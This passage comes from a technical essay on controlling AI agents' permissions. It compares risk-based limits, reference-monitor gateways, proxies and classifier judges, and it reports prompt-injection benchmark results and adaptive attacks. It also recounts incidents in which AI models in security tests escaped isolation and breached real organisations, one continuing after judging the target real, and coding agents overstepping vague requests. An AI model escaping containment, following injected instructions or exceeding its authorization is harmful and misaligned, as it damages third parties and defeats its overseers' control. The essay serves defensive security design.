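A method for producing such values already existed. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, a study by IBM and the Department of Defense, defined the risk of a request as its expected damage:

$$\text{risk}=(\text{probability of damage})\times(\text{value of damage})$$

One risk-adaptive design divides the scale of risk into bands. The system allows requests below a "soft boundary" and refuses those above a "hard boundary". In between, it allows requests with precautions, such as closer auditing or a deduction from the user's risk allowance. The organisation can move both boundaries as its tolerance for risk changes. NIST's SP 800-207, on zero trust, also describes systems that score requests.

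This formula suits payments better than secrets because the invoice shows the amount at stake. Suppose the company lets the agent release a payment on its own if the expected loss is under $5, asks Daniel, the supervisor, to approve it if the expected loss is from $5 to $500, and refuses it above that.

| Payment | Estimated chance of fraud | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 to a known supplier | 0.1% | $0.40 | Allow |
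| $4,000 to newly changed bank details | 5% | $200 | Ask Daniel |
| The same $4,000, with the risk misjudged | 0.1% | $4 | Allow |

Only the estimate has changed in the last row. The real chance of fraud is still 5%, but the company now sends out $4,000 without anyone checking the payment. Any estimate below 0.125% would have the same effect on a payment of that size. Although the calculation is deterministic, a wrong input can still lead to a wrong decision.

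### Why agents strengthen the case

Supporters of risk-based control argue that agents need it more than people do, mainly because an agent's task can change while it runs. An agent processing an invoice may find that it needs to correct an address, handle a credit note or call a new supplier's system. Standing access that covers all of these is more than most invoices require, and an attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can exploit the excess at any time.

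Broad access is also harder to justify for agents than for employees. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues argue in *RATION* (2026) that organisations can give staff more power than they need because most people act in good faith, fear being caught, and can do only so much in an hour. An agent has no job to lose and can act much faster than a person.

Taking tools away can make an agent useless. Du and colleagues, who work at the AI company Perplexity and two US universities, compared their own defence against prompt injection with 13 others. One of these, Tool Filter, restricts the agent's tools. On DTap, a benchmark with simulated tasks from 14 fields, it cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 11.2%, but the agent completed only 27.3% of its users' tasks under attack, down from 65.7% with no defence. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, no attack succeeded against Tool Filter,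 but the agent completed no tasks. Tool Filter is only one automated way of choosing tools, and a careful administrator might do better, but these results support the claim that a short list of tools fits poorly when nobody knows what the task will require.

### A test of risk limits on agents

RATION, the system that Du and colleagues built, combines limits from the user's request with limits based on past behaviour. Before a task begins, a language model reads the request and extracts any explicit constraints, such as a named recipient or a spending cap. It also assigns the task to a category, which has a list of permitted tools and thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. By default, each threshold is set so that about 95% of earlier runs without attacks fall within it.

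Ordinary software then checks every proposed call. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool outside the list. If a call would exceed a behavioural threshold, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, RATION | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | Tasks completed under attack, RATION |
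|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

On DTap, 31.1% of attacks succeeded against Progent and 29.2% against DRIFT, two earlier systems that also check actions against a policy. RATION also helped when nobody was attacking. In one test, a web address returned a "not found" error, and 83.3% of undefended runs responded unsafely, for instance by probing addresses the user hadn't asked for. No runs with RATION responded unsafely. In DTap's telecoms tasks, RATION used about a third more tokens than an undefended agent.

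These results are strong, but they are limited evidence for estimating risk, because most of the protection came from fairly ordinary rules that the software fitted to each task. Du and colleagues switched on the parts of RATION one at a time. On AgentDyn, the explicit constraints alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%, and the tool list reduced them to 5.9%. The behavioural thresholds reduced them to 1.4%, but tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecoms tasks, the thresholds stopped no additional attacks, though the agent completed slightly more work. RATION also doesn't estimate the probability or severity of damage, or weigh operational need, so it tests only part of what McGraw described.

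The past runs came from the same benchmarks as the test tasks, although Du and colleagues did not use the test tasks to set the thresholds. Past runs may be a poorer guide for a company whose work varies more from month to month.

### Designs without a test of the risk estimate

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, October 2025) proposes a design closer to RAdAC. An agent submits its goal, and a language model drafts the permissions for that task. Each tool has a risk score, and the task's score is that of its riskiest tool. The model also estimates its uncertainty about the draft. If either number is above its threshold, a person decides. Otherwise, the system issues a temporary credential.

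Fleming and colleagues, who work at Cisco, illustrate this with two invented cases. A sales report needs tools with risk scores of 3 and 2 out of 10, so the system approves it automatically. An agent that wants to isolate a hacked database needs a firewall tool with a score of 9.5, so the request goes to a security analyst. Fleming and colleagues report no experiments and name calibration and prompt injection as unsolved problems. Because each score applies to a whole tool, payments of $400 and $4,000 would get the same score unless the company split the payment tool in two.

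Other designs adapt to context without calculating an expected loss. *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes tailoring answers to the person asking, so that a junior analyst might get part of a data set where a conventional system would refuse the whole request. *MetaPermit* (2026) uses a language model to infer attributes of each request. *AgentGuard* (2026) applies attribute rules to an agent's tool calls, on the grounds that attackers can still bypass defences that only improve the model.

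### Estimating rare losses

The oldest objection to RAdAC is that nobody has the data it needs. McGraw's own list of challenges included collecting this data, calculating risk in real time and measuring operational need. Du and colleagues found that earlier work on risk-based control had mostly not gone beyond the design stage.

The invoice example shows how much data a threshold can require. If the company has made 1,000 similar payments with no fraud, it can rule out only fraud rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a $4,000 payment has an expected loss of $12, which is over the $5 limit. The company would need about 2,400 payments without fraud to rule out rates above 0.125%, the rate at which the expected loss is $5. Even then, the figure holds only if fraudsters don't change their methods.

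Cheng and colleagues replied that every access policy is a guess about the future, and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. They argued that it is often enough to rank requests by how likely misuse is, then assign probabilities that rise with the rank and adjust them with experience. This is a fair answer to supporters of fixed roles, who also accept an unknown risk when they grant a permission. But ranking alone can't determine whether a payment's risk is above or below $5. A company with little data can use its highest plausible estimate instead of its best guess. The $4,000 payment would then go to Daniel, but he would have more requests to approve, and he may stop reading them carefully if there are too many.

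### Signals suited to agents

Many familiar risk signals describe people. Kandala and colleagues give the example of a payment made at a normal hour for the user, from a computer they have used before. An agent may run day and night in the same data centre. If an injected instruction takes it over, its location, device and credentials stay the same.

The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why such a signal is useless:

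$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{no fraud}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{fraud})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{no fraud})}\times\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{no fraud})}$$

When a signal is equally likely with and without fraud, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. Location and working hours are signals of this kind for the invoice agent.

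The company can learn more from the agent's behaviour during the task. On AgentDyn, Du and colleagues compared runs of the same request with and without an attack. The attacked runs had more tool calls, more calls that changed data or contacted outsiders, and higher token use. Suppose 5% of honest invoice tasks and 50% of fraudulent ones exceed the threshold for such calls. Exceeding it then multiplies the odds of fraud by ten. An initial estimate of 0.1% rises to about 1%, and the expected loss on the $4,000 payment rises from $4 to about $40, so the payment is referred to Daniel.

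The same threshold would also flag about 500 of 10,000 honest tasks. With three thresholds at the 95th percentile, the total could reach 1,500 if each one flagged different tasks. The company might do better by checking facts about the payment itself, such as whether the account is new and whether the amount is normal for that supplier.

### Inputs an attacker can shape

An attacker who can't change the policy can still try to change the risk estimate. They could send small, genuine invoices for months until the system counts them as a known supplier. They could also keep the agent's behaviour normal. Changing an account number takes only one call, which is unlikely to exceed a limit on the number of calls.

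RATION's explicit constraints might not help here either. They work well when a user names a recipient or an amount. Maria's request to deal with this morning's invoices contains neither, so the software has little to enforce.

Du and colleagues gave attackers a description of RATION and let them refine their text over up to 200 attempts per task. In the telecoms tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with another. Both methods succeeded only by altering the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes nobody can tamper with. When Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each task, each method's success rate fell to 1.2%, even when the attackers adapted to the new protection.

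The result supports answering this objection in a practical way, by calculating risk from sources that neither the agent nor outsiders can edit. The company can take the date of the last bank change from a protected log, and confirm new details by calling a phone number it already had. It should ignore any claim of urgency in the invoice. This makes operational need harder to measure, since the supplier's letter is often the only sign that a payment is urgent, and Maria or Daniel would have to confirm the urgency.

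### Risk budgets and hard limits

A system that considers each request alone can permit too much risk, even if its estimates are accurate. A payment with an expected loss of $4 passes the company's test. Two hundred such payments would also pass, although their combined expected loss is $800 and the company would refuse a single payment with an expected loss that large.

A risk budget limits the total risk. JASON suggested tradable tokens, each equal to the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance view one document on screen for a day. Cheng and colleagues proposed giving each user a line of risk credit, as on a credit card, and having managers reward those who achieve good results for the risk they take.

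Their scheme needs two changes for agents. It charges only for the part of a risk above the soft boundary, so the $4,000 payment at 5% would cost $195 of credit and the 200 smaller ones would cost nothing. An agent can make small requests very quickly, so the company should charge the full expected loss of every request. The scheme also depends on the user caring about the rewards. The company could charge the budget to Maria, who does care, but she may not see each payment before it goes out.

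Any error in the risk estimates carries over to a budget based on them. Suppose the agent may use up $50 of expected loss a day. If the estimated chance of fraud on a $400 payment is 0.1%, each payment uses $0.40 of the budget, so the agent can make 125 of them. If an attacker is behind the payments and the true chance of fraud is 5%, the real expected loss is $2,500.

Hard limits on the number or total value of payments don't have this weakness, because the software only has to count the payments or add them up. They also prevent large losses that a rule based on expected loss can allow. A payment of $4 million with an estimated fraud risk of one in a million has an expected loss of $4, so the company's rule would let it through without approval. A cap of $10,000 a day on payments to recently changed accounts would limit the company's daily loss from those payments to $10,000, even if its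 risk estimates are wrong.

The cap has to stay fixed during the task. RATION keeps its spending limits fixed, but it raises a behavioural threshold by half each time the agent reaches it, so a threshold of 10 calls becomes 15, then 22.5, then 33.75. An agent that keeps making calls can therefore go well past the original number. Du and colleagues chose this for tests without a person present, and suggest asking the user in interactive systems. A fixed cap will sometimes block a large payment that the company urgently needs to make, and Daniel would then have to release it himself.

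## The case for enforcing permissions outside the model

A daily cap on payments protects the company only if the agent can't bypass the software that applies it. The same is true of a role, an attribute rule or a risk limit. Some engineers therefore care more about where the company enforces a rule than about which rule it picks. They want ordinary software outside the model to check every call.

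### The reference monitor

The idea is more than fifty years old. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained that the hard problem was a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs. Locks and protected phone lines keep outsiders away, but they don't stop authorized users from doing harm. An agent that has read an invoice containing malicious instructions poses a similar problem, because its credentials are valid but an attacker may be influencing how it uses them.

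Anderson and his panel proposed that the system check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. They called this concept a reference monitor. The mechanism that carries it out has to meet three requirements:

- It must always run. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security mechanism, and someone has to verify them too.
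- It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can change the mechanism can permit anything.
- It must be small enough to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

A Honeywell computer of the time failed this test. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check switched off. Treating the operating system itself as the security mechanism would not have helped, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had already broken into it.

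An agent's tools can create the same gap. If the payment tool connects to the database with an administrator's password, the database will accept anything the tool sends. The tool is then part of the security mechanism, so the company has to verify it as carefully as the gateway.

Anderson's concept assumes that the system has identified each user correctly, that the hardware works, and that other measures protect the machines and the connections to them. With agents, identification is the difficult part, because the gateway has to know whom the agent is working for. NIST's catalogue of security controls now includes the reference monitor as control AC-25.

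### Every tool call as an untrusted request

Applied to agents, the concept means that the gateway treats each tool call like a web form filled in by a stranger. The tool for preparing payments might work like this:

```
prepare_payment(order_number, amount, credential):
    # if any "require", lookup or log entry fails, stop here
    agent, user = identify(credential)
    require may(agent, "prepare payment")
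    require may(user, "prepare payment")
    order = orders.find(order_number)
    require order.status == "approved"
    require amount > 0
    require order.already_drafted + amount <= order.total
    supplier = suppliers.find(order.supplier_id)
    if supplier.days_since_bank_change < 30:
        require supervisor_approves(order, amount, supplier)
    log.append(agent, user, order_number, amount)
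    payments.create_draft(order, supplier.bank_account, amount)
```

The model supplies only an order number and an amount. The call has no field for a bank account, so the model can't use it to redirect the money, even if it has been told that the supplier has changed banks. The call also has no field for reasons, so a claim that the payment is urgent has no effect.

The tool can still prepare a payment that the company shouldn't make, because the model might choose the wrong order or pay for goods that never arrived. Even without a model error, two simultaneous calls for the same order could together exceed the amount left on it, because the tool may check each one before recording the other's payment. The tool therefore has to handle calls for the same order one at a time.

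### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Engineers would call this check deterministic. The word is often used loosely, and it can blur three separate properties:

- **Fixed rule:** the same inputs always produce the same answer.
- **Trusted inputs:** neither the agent nor an outsider can alter the facts that the rule uses.
- **No way round:** every call that could have the effect has to pass the check.

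Suppose a second model reads each invoice and rates the risk of fraud from 0 to 1, and the gateway refuses any payment with a score above 0.2. The threshold is fixed, but the score comes from a model that has just read the attacker's text, which might include reasons to give a low score. The threshold also doesn't stop payments that bypass the gateway, such as one made by a command typed directly into the payment database.

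An example in *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) has a similar weakness. Agentao is software that runs an agent and controls its tools. In the example, it lets a customer-support agent send a reply only if the call includes a confidence value of at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues present this as a way to separate the model's judgement from the decision to authorize. But the model fills in the confidence value, so an agent that follows a hidden instruction to send a message can also follow one to write "0.95".

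The payment tool above has a fixed rule, and its inputs are trusted if the agent can't edit orders, supplier records or the dates of bank changes. Nobody can tell from the tool's code whether the agent could bypass it, because that depends on the rest of the company's systems.

### Small failure rates over many attempts

A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attacks sounds strong. But if it fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ attempts is

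$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attacker can send 1,000 emails for almost nothing, and may need only one to work. If a safeguard fails 0.1% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts is 63%. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance is over 99.99%. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the safeguard could fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. Demonstrating such a low rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

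Failures may come in bunches rather than independently. Suppose a software update has a 0.1% chance of disabling the safeguard completely, and the safeguard otherwise stops every attack. The chance of any failure over the next 1,000 attacks is then only 0.1%, but if the safeguard is disabled, all 1,000 get through. The expected number of failures is one, the same as if each attack independently had a 0.1% chance of success, yet a company might survive one fraudulent payment and not a thousand.

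Attackers also learn from their attempts. Someone who finds wording that works will reuse it, so the failure rate against them may rise far above the test average. RATION's failure rate rose in this way when Du and colleagues let attackers refine their text.

Deterministic checks fail too. If the payment tool has a bug, an attacker who finds it can exploit it every time. However, a programmer can fix the bug and confirm that the same call no longer works, whereas retraining a model usually only makes a bad response less likely.

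### A test of prompts against a proxy

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares the two approaches most directly. Uppala assembled 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each by its field, such as payments or analytics. The tools are in the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that many agents use to find and call tools.

He then wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool from a field outside its role. Some name the forbidden operation, some only imply it, some claim special authority, and the rest begin with a harmless request that leads to a forbidden one. In each task, the model saw between 71 and 182 tools, some permitted and some forbidden.

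Each model attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, it had no guidance. In the second, its prompt listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others. In the third, a proxy between the model and the tools removed forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool, with 95% confidence intervals for the prompt condition.

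| Model | No guidance | List of permitted tools in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% (30.5–43.9%) | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% (1.8–7.7%) | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% (7.4–16.9%) | 0% |

The prompt helped Llama a lot and Qwen only a little. Claims of authority worked especially well on Claude Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks when it had no guidance and in 22% when it had the list. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer messaged an analytics agent to demand an urgent $5,000 refund. Without guidance, Claude Haiku called the refund tool.

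Uppala set the models to give repeatable answers, but repeatability doesn't make a model a control, because it can make the same wrong choice every time.

The test probably makes prompts look worse than they are, because the models had to call a tool and couldn't decline. In a separate test, Uppala let them decline and gave each one 100 requests that its permitted tools couldn't satisfy. With the list in the prompt, Claude Haiku made no tool call for 99 of them, Qwen for 35 and Llama for 13. Claude Haiku might therefore break the rule much less often in ordinary use than the 11.5% suggests. But it also completed fewer than a fifth of 140 legitimate requests, so it may just have been reluctant to call tools.

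Compared with the prompt, the proxy raised the share of legitimate requests that Llama completed from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. Uppala attributes the differences to the models seeing different sets of tools and reports that the proxy never refused a permitted call.

The zeros in the last column follow from the design. The proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token, looks up which fields the role covers, and returns only the tools for those fields. It checks again when the model makes a call, so a call to a forbidden tool fails even if the model invents the tool's name or copies it from an injection. The test results alone, 200 tasks without a failure, would only rule out failure rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Anderson similarly wrote that when a team hired to break into a computer fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure.

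The proxy's guarantee by design holds only if its assumptions do, and Uppala lists what the proxy does not defend against. Someone who steals the key that signs the tokens can claim any role, and someone who tampers with the list of tools can add malicious descriptions to it. If an agent hands its task to another agent with broader permissions, the proxy does not prevent the second agent from using them. The zeros also cover only tools from a forbidden field, so harmful use of a permitted tool would not appear in them.

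Uppala tested only one wording of the prompt, and none of the three models is among the strongest of 2026. Better prompts and newer models might well fail less often, which would weaken the case against relying on prompts. The proxy's guarantee would stay the same because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Rules over the inputs to a tool

Uppala's proxy decides by the kind of tool, so it is as coarse as a fixed role. Agentao also examines the inputs to each call. Its decision function can be written as

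$$\text{decision}=D(t,a,s,P)$$

where $t$ is the tool, $a$ the inputs to the call, $s$ the current state of the system and $P$ the policy. The decision has three possible outcomes: allow the call, deny it, or "prompt", which means that the software asks a person or the surrounding application to confirm it. For each call, Agentao works through these steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

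1. It denies calls that its built-in safety checks treat as always unsafe.
2. In read-only mode, it denies any tool that can change something.
3. It denies calls that match a prohibition set for this particular run.
4. It applies the rules of the application's owner, and then the general rules of the current mode.
5. If nothing has matched, it asks for confirmation when the tool is marked as needing it, and otherwise allows the call.

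Agentao checks prohibitions for the current run first, so a broad rule that allows a tool can't cancel them. The last step is weaker. Agentao is meant to reject malformed calls and unknown tools, but it allows a call to a known tool if no rule covers the tool and nobody marked it for confirmation. The company would need to add a final rule that denies everything else.

Jin and colleagues report no measurements of how well Agentao works. They point out that nobody may be there to confirm a call during an overnight run, so the owner has to decide in advance what the agent may do.

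Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from the opposite default and block any call that no rule allows. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool under conditions on its inputs. In simplified form, a policy for the invoice agent might read:

```
allow  prepare_payment when amount <= 5000
allow  send_email      when to matches "@supplier.example$"
forbid release_payment
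```

Rules that forbid override rules that allow. The conditions cover only the inputs in the call, so a rule can limit the amount but can't check whether a manager approved the order. The tool would still have to check that.

Writing a separate policy for every task by hand would take too long, so Progent has a language model do it. The model drafts a policy from the user's request before the agent reads any outside material. As the agent works, the model may propose changes, and by then an attacker's text could have influenced it. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

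$$A(P')\subseteq A(P)$$

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks whether the new policy is broader than the old one by searching for a call that only the new one allows. If it finds one, the change needs approval, so a hijacked model can't expand the agent's permissions on its own.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate to 3.9%, compared with 70.3% for an undefended agent. The agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before. These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, and only 6% of the policy changes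 needed approval. On ASB, handwritten rules also stopped every attack.

In the tests by Du and colleagues, however, Progent reduced successful attacks on the DTap benchmark by only about a fifth. Even a perfectly enforced policy can let an attack through if it is too broad or the attack uses only permitted calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises both ways of writing Progent's policies because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and a model that updates the rules relies on prompts for its own protection. The solver partly addresses this criticism because it catches every expansion of permissions, whatever led the model to propose it, but it can't determine whether the agent needs the new permission.

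Progent can also leave some tools unchecked. Users can install it as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but the proxy doesn't intercept calls to tools built into the agent. Developers can cover those tools by adding Progent to the agent's code. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that need no extra permission, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product.

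When Progent blocks a call, its standard message gives the reason and invites the agent to try other tools or inputs. Agentao instead instructs the model not to look for another way to do the same thing. Trying other routes does little harm and may help the agent finish its task if the checks cover every route, but otherwise Progent's message encourages the agent to find one they miss.

### Which actions need a deterministic check

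Checking every call adds little delay. Uppala measured a median of about 1.5 milliseconds for the proxy to produce a list of tools on a single test machine. Writing and maintaining the rules is a much larger burden, so it makes sense to start with actions where even a rare failure is unacceptable. These include actions that disable the protection around everything else and actions that cause harm the company can't reverse.

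| Action | Why one failure matters | Check for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Using a credential | A stolen password can work on routes that bypass the gateway | The gateway adds the password after it approves a call, and the model never sees it |
| Changing the policy | One change can switch off every other rule | The agent's account can't write to the policy |
| Deleting records permanently | Nobody can restore them | The tool moves records to an archive that only a person can empty |
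| Releasing a payment | The bank may be unable to recover the money | The payment system accepts a release only from a supervisor's account |
| Opening a network connection | Data can leave, and the agent can reach systems with no gateway | A firewall blocks every address that is not on a list |
| Changing the log | The company can no longer establish what happened | The gateway writes the log, and the agent can't edit it |
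| Revoking access | A hijacked agent may ignore an instruction to stop | The gateway checks at every call whether the agent's access is still valid |

The other reason to start with these decisions is that software can make all of them from facts the company controls, such as an account name, a network address or the state of a credential. No database field records whether an email is misleading or whether a supplier's explanation makes sense, so a fixed rule about either would need a model or a person to supply its inputs. A rule that checks one call at a time can also miss harm from a series of permitted calls, such as reading a contract and then emailing it. Preventing that harm requires rules on where data may go.

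Revocation is easy to get wrong. Many systems issue a credential that stays valid for a set time, perhaps an hour. If the gateway checks only the expiry time, an agent whose access the company revoked at 9:05 can keep preparing payments until 10:00. Checking a list of revoked credentials at every call closes this gap, but the agent then has to stop work whenever the list is unavailable. For payments, that delay is usually a smaller risk than letting a revoked agent continue.

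### Laboratory tests that reached real systems

In 2026, two AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. To measure how well the models could attack computers, the companies had removed or reduced the safeguards that normally discourage such attacks. Containing the models therefore depended heavily on the barriers between them and the outside world.

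Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that gained access to the systems of three organisations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but nothing outside the prompt enforced this, because a configuration error had left the test machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company running the tests, knew about the error. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation at length.

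That sentence may have made matters worse. According to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, it led the models in some cases to believe that real companies were part of the simulation. The models' judgement was not a reliable substitute for the missing barrier either. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after concluding that the target was probably real.

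The incidents also went unnoticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. The earliest dated from April. Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) that two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them. A firewall that blocked outside addresses by default would have addressed the basic problem, but only if someone had confirmed that it was working. A simple precaution is to try an outside connection from the test machine before each run and cancel the run if the connection succeeds.

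OpenAI's case is harder for supporters of outside enforcement because controls outside the models were already in place. In July, its models got past controls that should have isolated them from the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to weaknesses in infrastructure that the tests shared with other work. In Anderson's terms, that infrastructure had become part of the security mechanism, but nobody had verified it to the standard required of one.

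OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that models were leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Outside evidence on those weeks is limited. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic says METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to records from outside the period in which they occurred.

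Both cases are evidence against relying on a model's beliefs about its limits. OpenAI's case also suggests that a barrier outside the model needs to be simple and separate from other systems, since a capable agent may find flaws that its developers missed. Neither case shows how much the models' usual internal safeguards would have helped, because the companies had reduced or disabled them. If the barrier is flawed, a model less willing to attack could still prevent some of the harm. Anthropic has since strengthened the isolation of its tests and added real-time monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026).

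## The case for judgement by models and by people

Fixed checks can't settle every call, because whether a call is right often depends on what the user meant. Some engineers therefore want a model or a person to judge such calls.

### Where written rules run out

*Sapien* (2026), which describes a policy engine for agents, considers a general-purpose assistant with a tool for sending money. Sending money is right if the user asked the assistant to pay refunds, but theft if the user asked only for a summary of their inbox. A rule fixed before the request must either permit the tool, which allows the theft, or forbid it, which blocks the refunds. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the general point that the same action can be legitimate in one context and a breach in another.

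The problem also arises without an attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete copies of the code on the shared server as well. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else.

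The invoice agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose Maria asks for a list of unpaid invoices, and the agent starts preparing payments for them. The orders are approved and the amounts match, so the payments pass every check in the payment tool. A reviewer who reads Maria's request can see that she asked only for a list.

The simplest way to get such judgement is to rely on the acting model's training and its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. But the models in Uppala's tests sometimes chose tools forbidden in their prompts, so developers have tried adding a separate judge.

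### A classifier in place of the permission prompt

Claude Code originally asked the user before it ran most commands or changed files. In its auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, makes that decision:

1. Calls that only read or search go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder and calls that match narrow rules the user has set.
2. The classifier reviews every other call and gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
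3. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier reasons through the case and makes the final decision.
4. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software turns to the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because attackers hide instructions in them. A separate detector scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. But the classifier also loses useful context. If the invoice agent proposed a new account number for a supplier, the classifier would receive the number and Maria's request but not the supplier's letter, so it would have little basis for telling a genuine change from a forged one.

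In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite shared history.

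An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used 128 requests that were deliberately vague about scope or risk. It found a much higher miss rate, partly because edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier. According to a second-hand summary, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the miss rate was 81% for all unauthorized actions and 70% for those the classifier reviewed. Another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checking, and careful people might well disagree about what a vague request covers. These figures come from hard cases, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use, but vague requests like Maria's are common in offices.

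Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The company reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety firm, fell from 12% to 7%.

### Can a model apply a permission correctly?

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether authorization affects the judgements of reviewing models. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation, such as a refund, in four contexts. The operation was lawful in two contexts and forbidden in the other two, for instance because someone had withdrawn the permission. A reviewer that gives the same answer in all four contexts is therefore wrong half the time.

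Two of eight reviewing systems made no mistakes on the 160 test cases. Most of the others both approved forbidden requests and refused permitted ones. A filter for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, which is unsurprising, since an unauthorized refund reads just like an authorized one.

Jing and colleagues then took 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control products. The best reviewer, Qwen3.5-27B, read the rules as text and answered 99.1% correctly, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. The products' own software answered all 1,215 correctly. A company that has already written its policy in a form that software can apply gains nothing by asking a model to apply it, so the case for a model rests on requests that no written policy settles.

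### Policies that a model writes for each task

A model can also use its judgement before the agent starts, by writing a policy for ordinary software to enforce, as in Progent. In Conseca, the system in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025), the model that writes the policy reads only the user's request and context the developer trusts, such as folder names. It never reads external emails or web pages, so an attacker's text can't influence the policy.

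*Contextual Agent Security* concedes that the policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants. For Maria's request to deal with this morning's invoices, the model would have to guess whether she meant to include changes of bank details, and without reading the invoices it can't know that any supplier has changed banks.

In *ActGov* (2026), a model does its work even earlier, drafting the rules before the company deploys the agent. It uses descriptions of the tools, records of harmless runs and past attacks. A verification step checks each change to the rules. During a task, a model only sorts the context into a fixed set of categories, and the rules determine which actions are allowed. An attacker who can influence the sorting could still cause the wrong rule to apply.

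A low rate of successful attacks doesn't prove that such a policy is tight, because the agent may simply never have tried the calls it wrongly allows. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, test for this by asking a defence about calls that the agent didn't make. In one task, an agent has to raise a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. They ask the defence whether it would also allow the agent to redirect a different payment to a stranger. Their measure of excess access is

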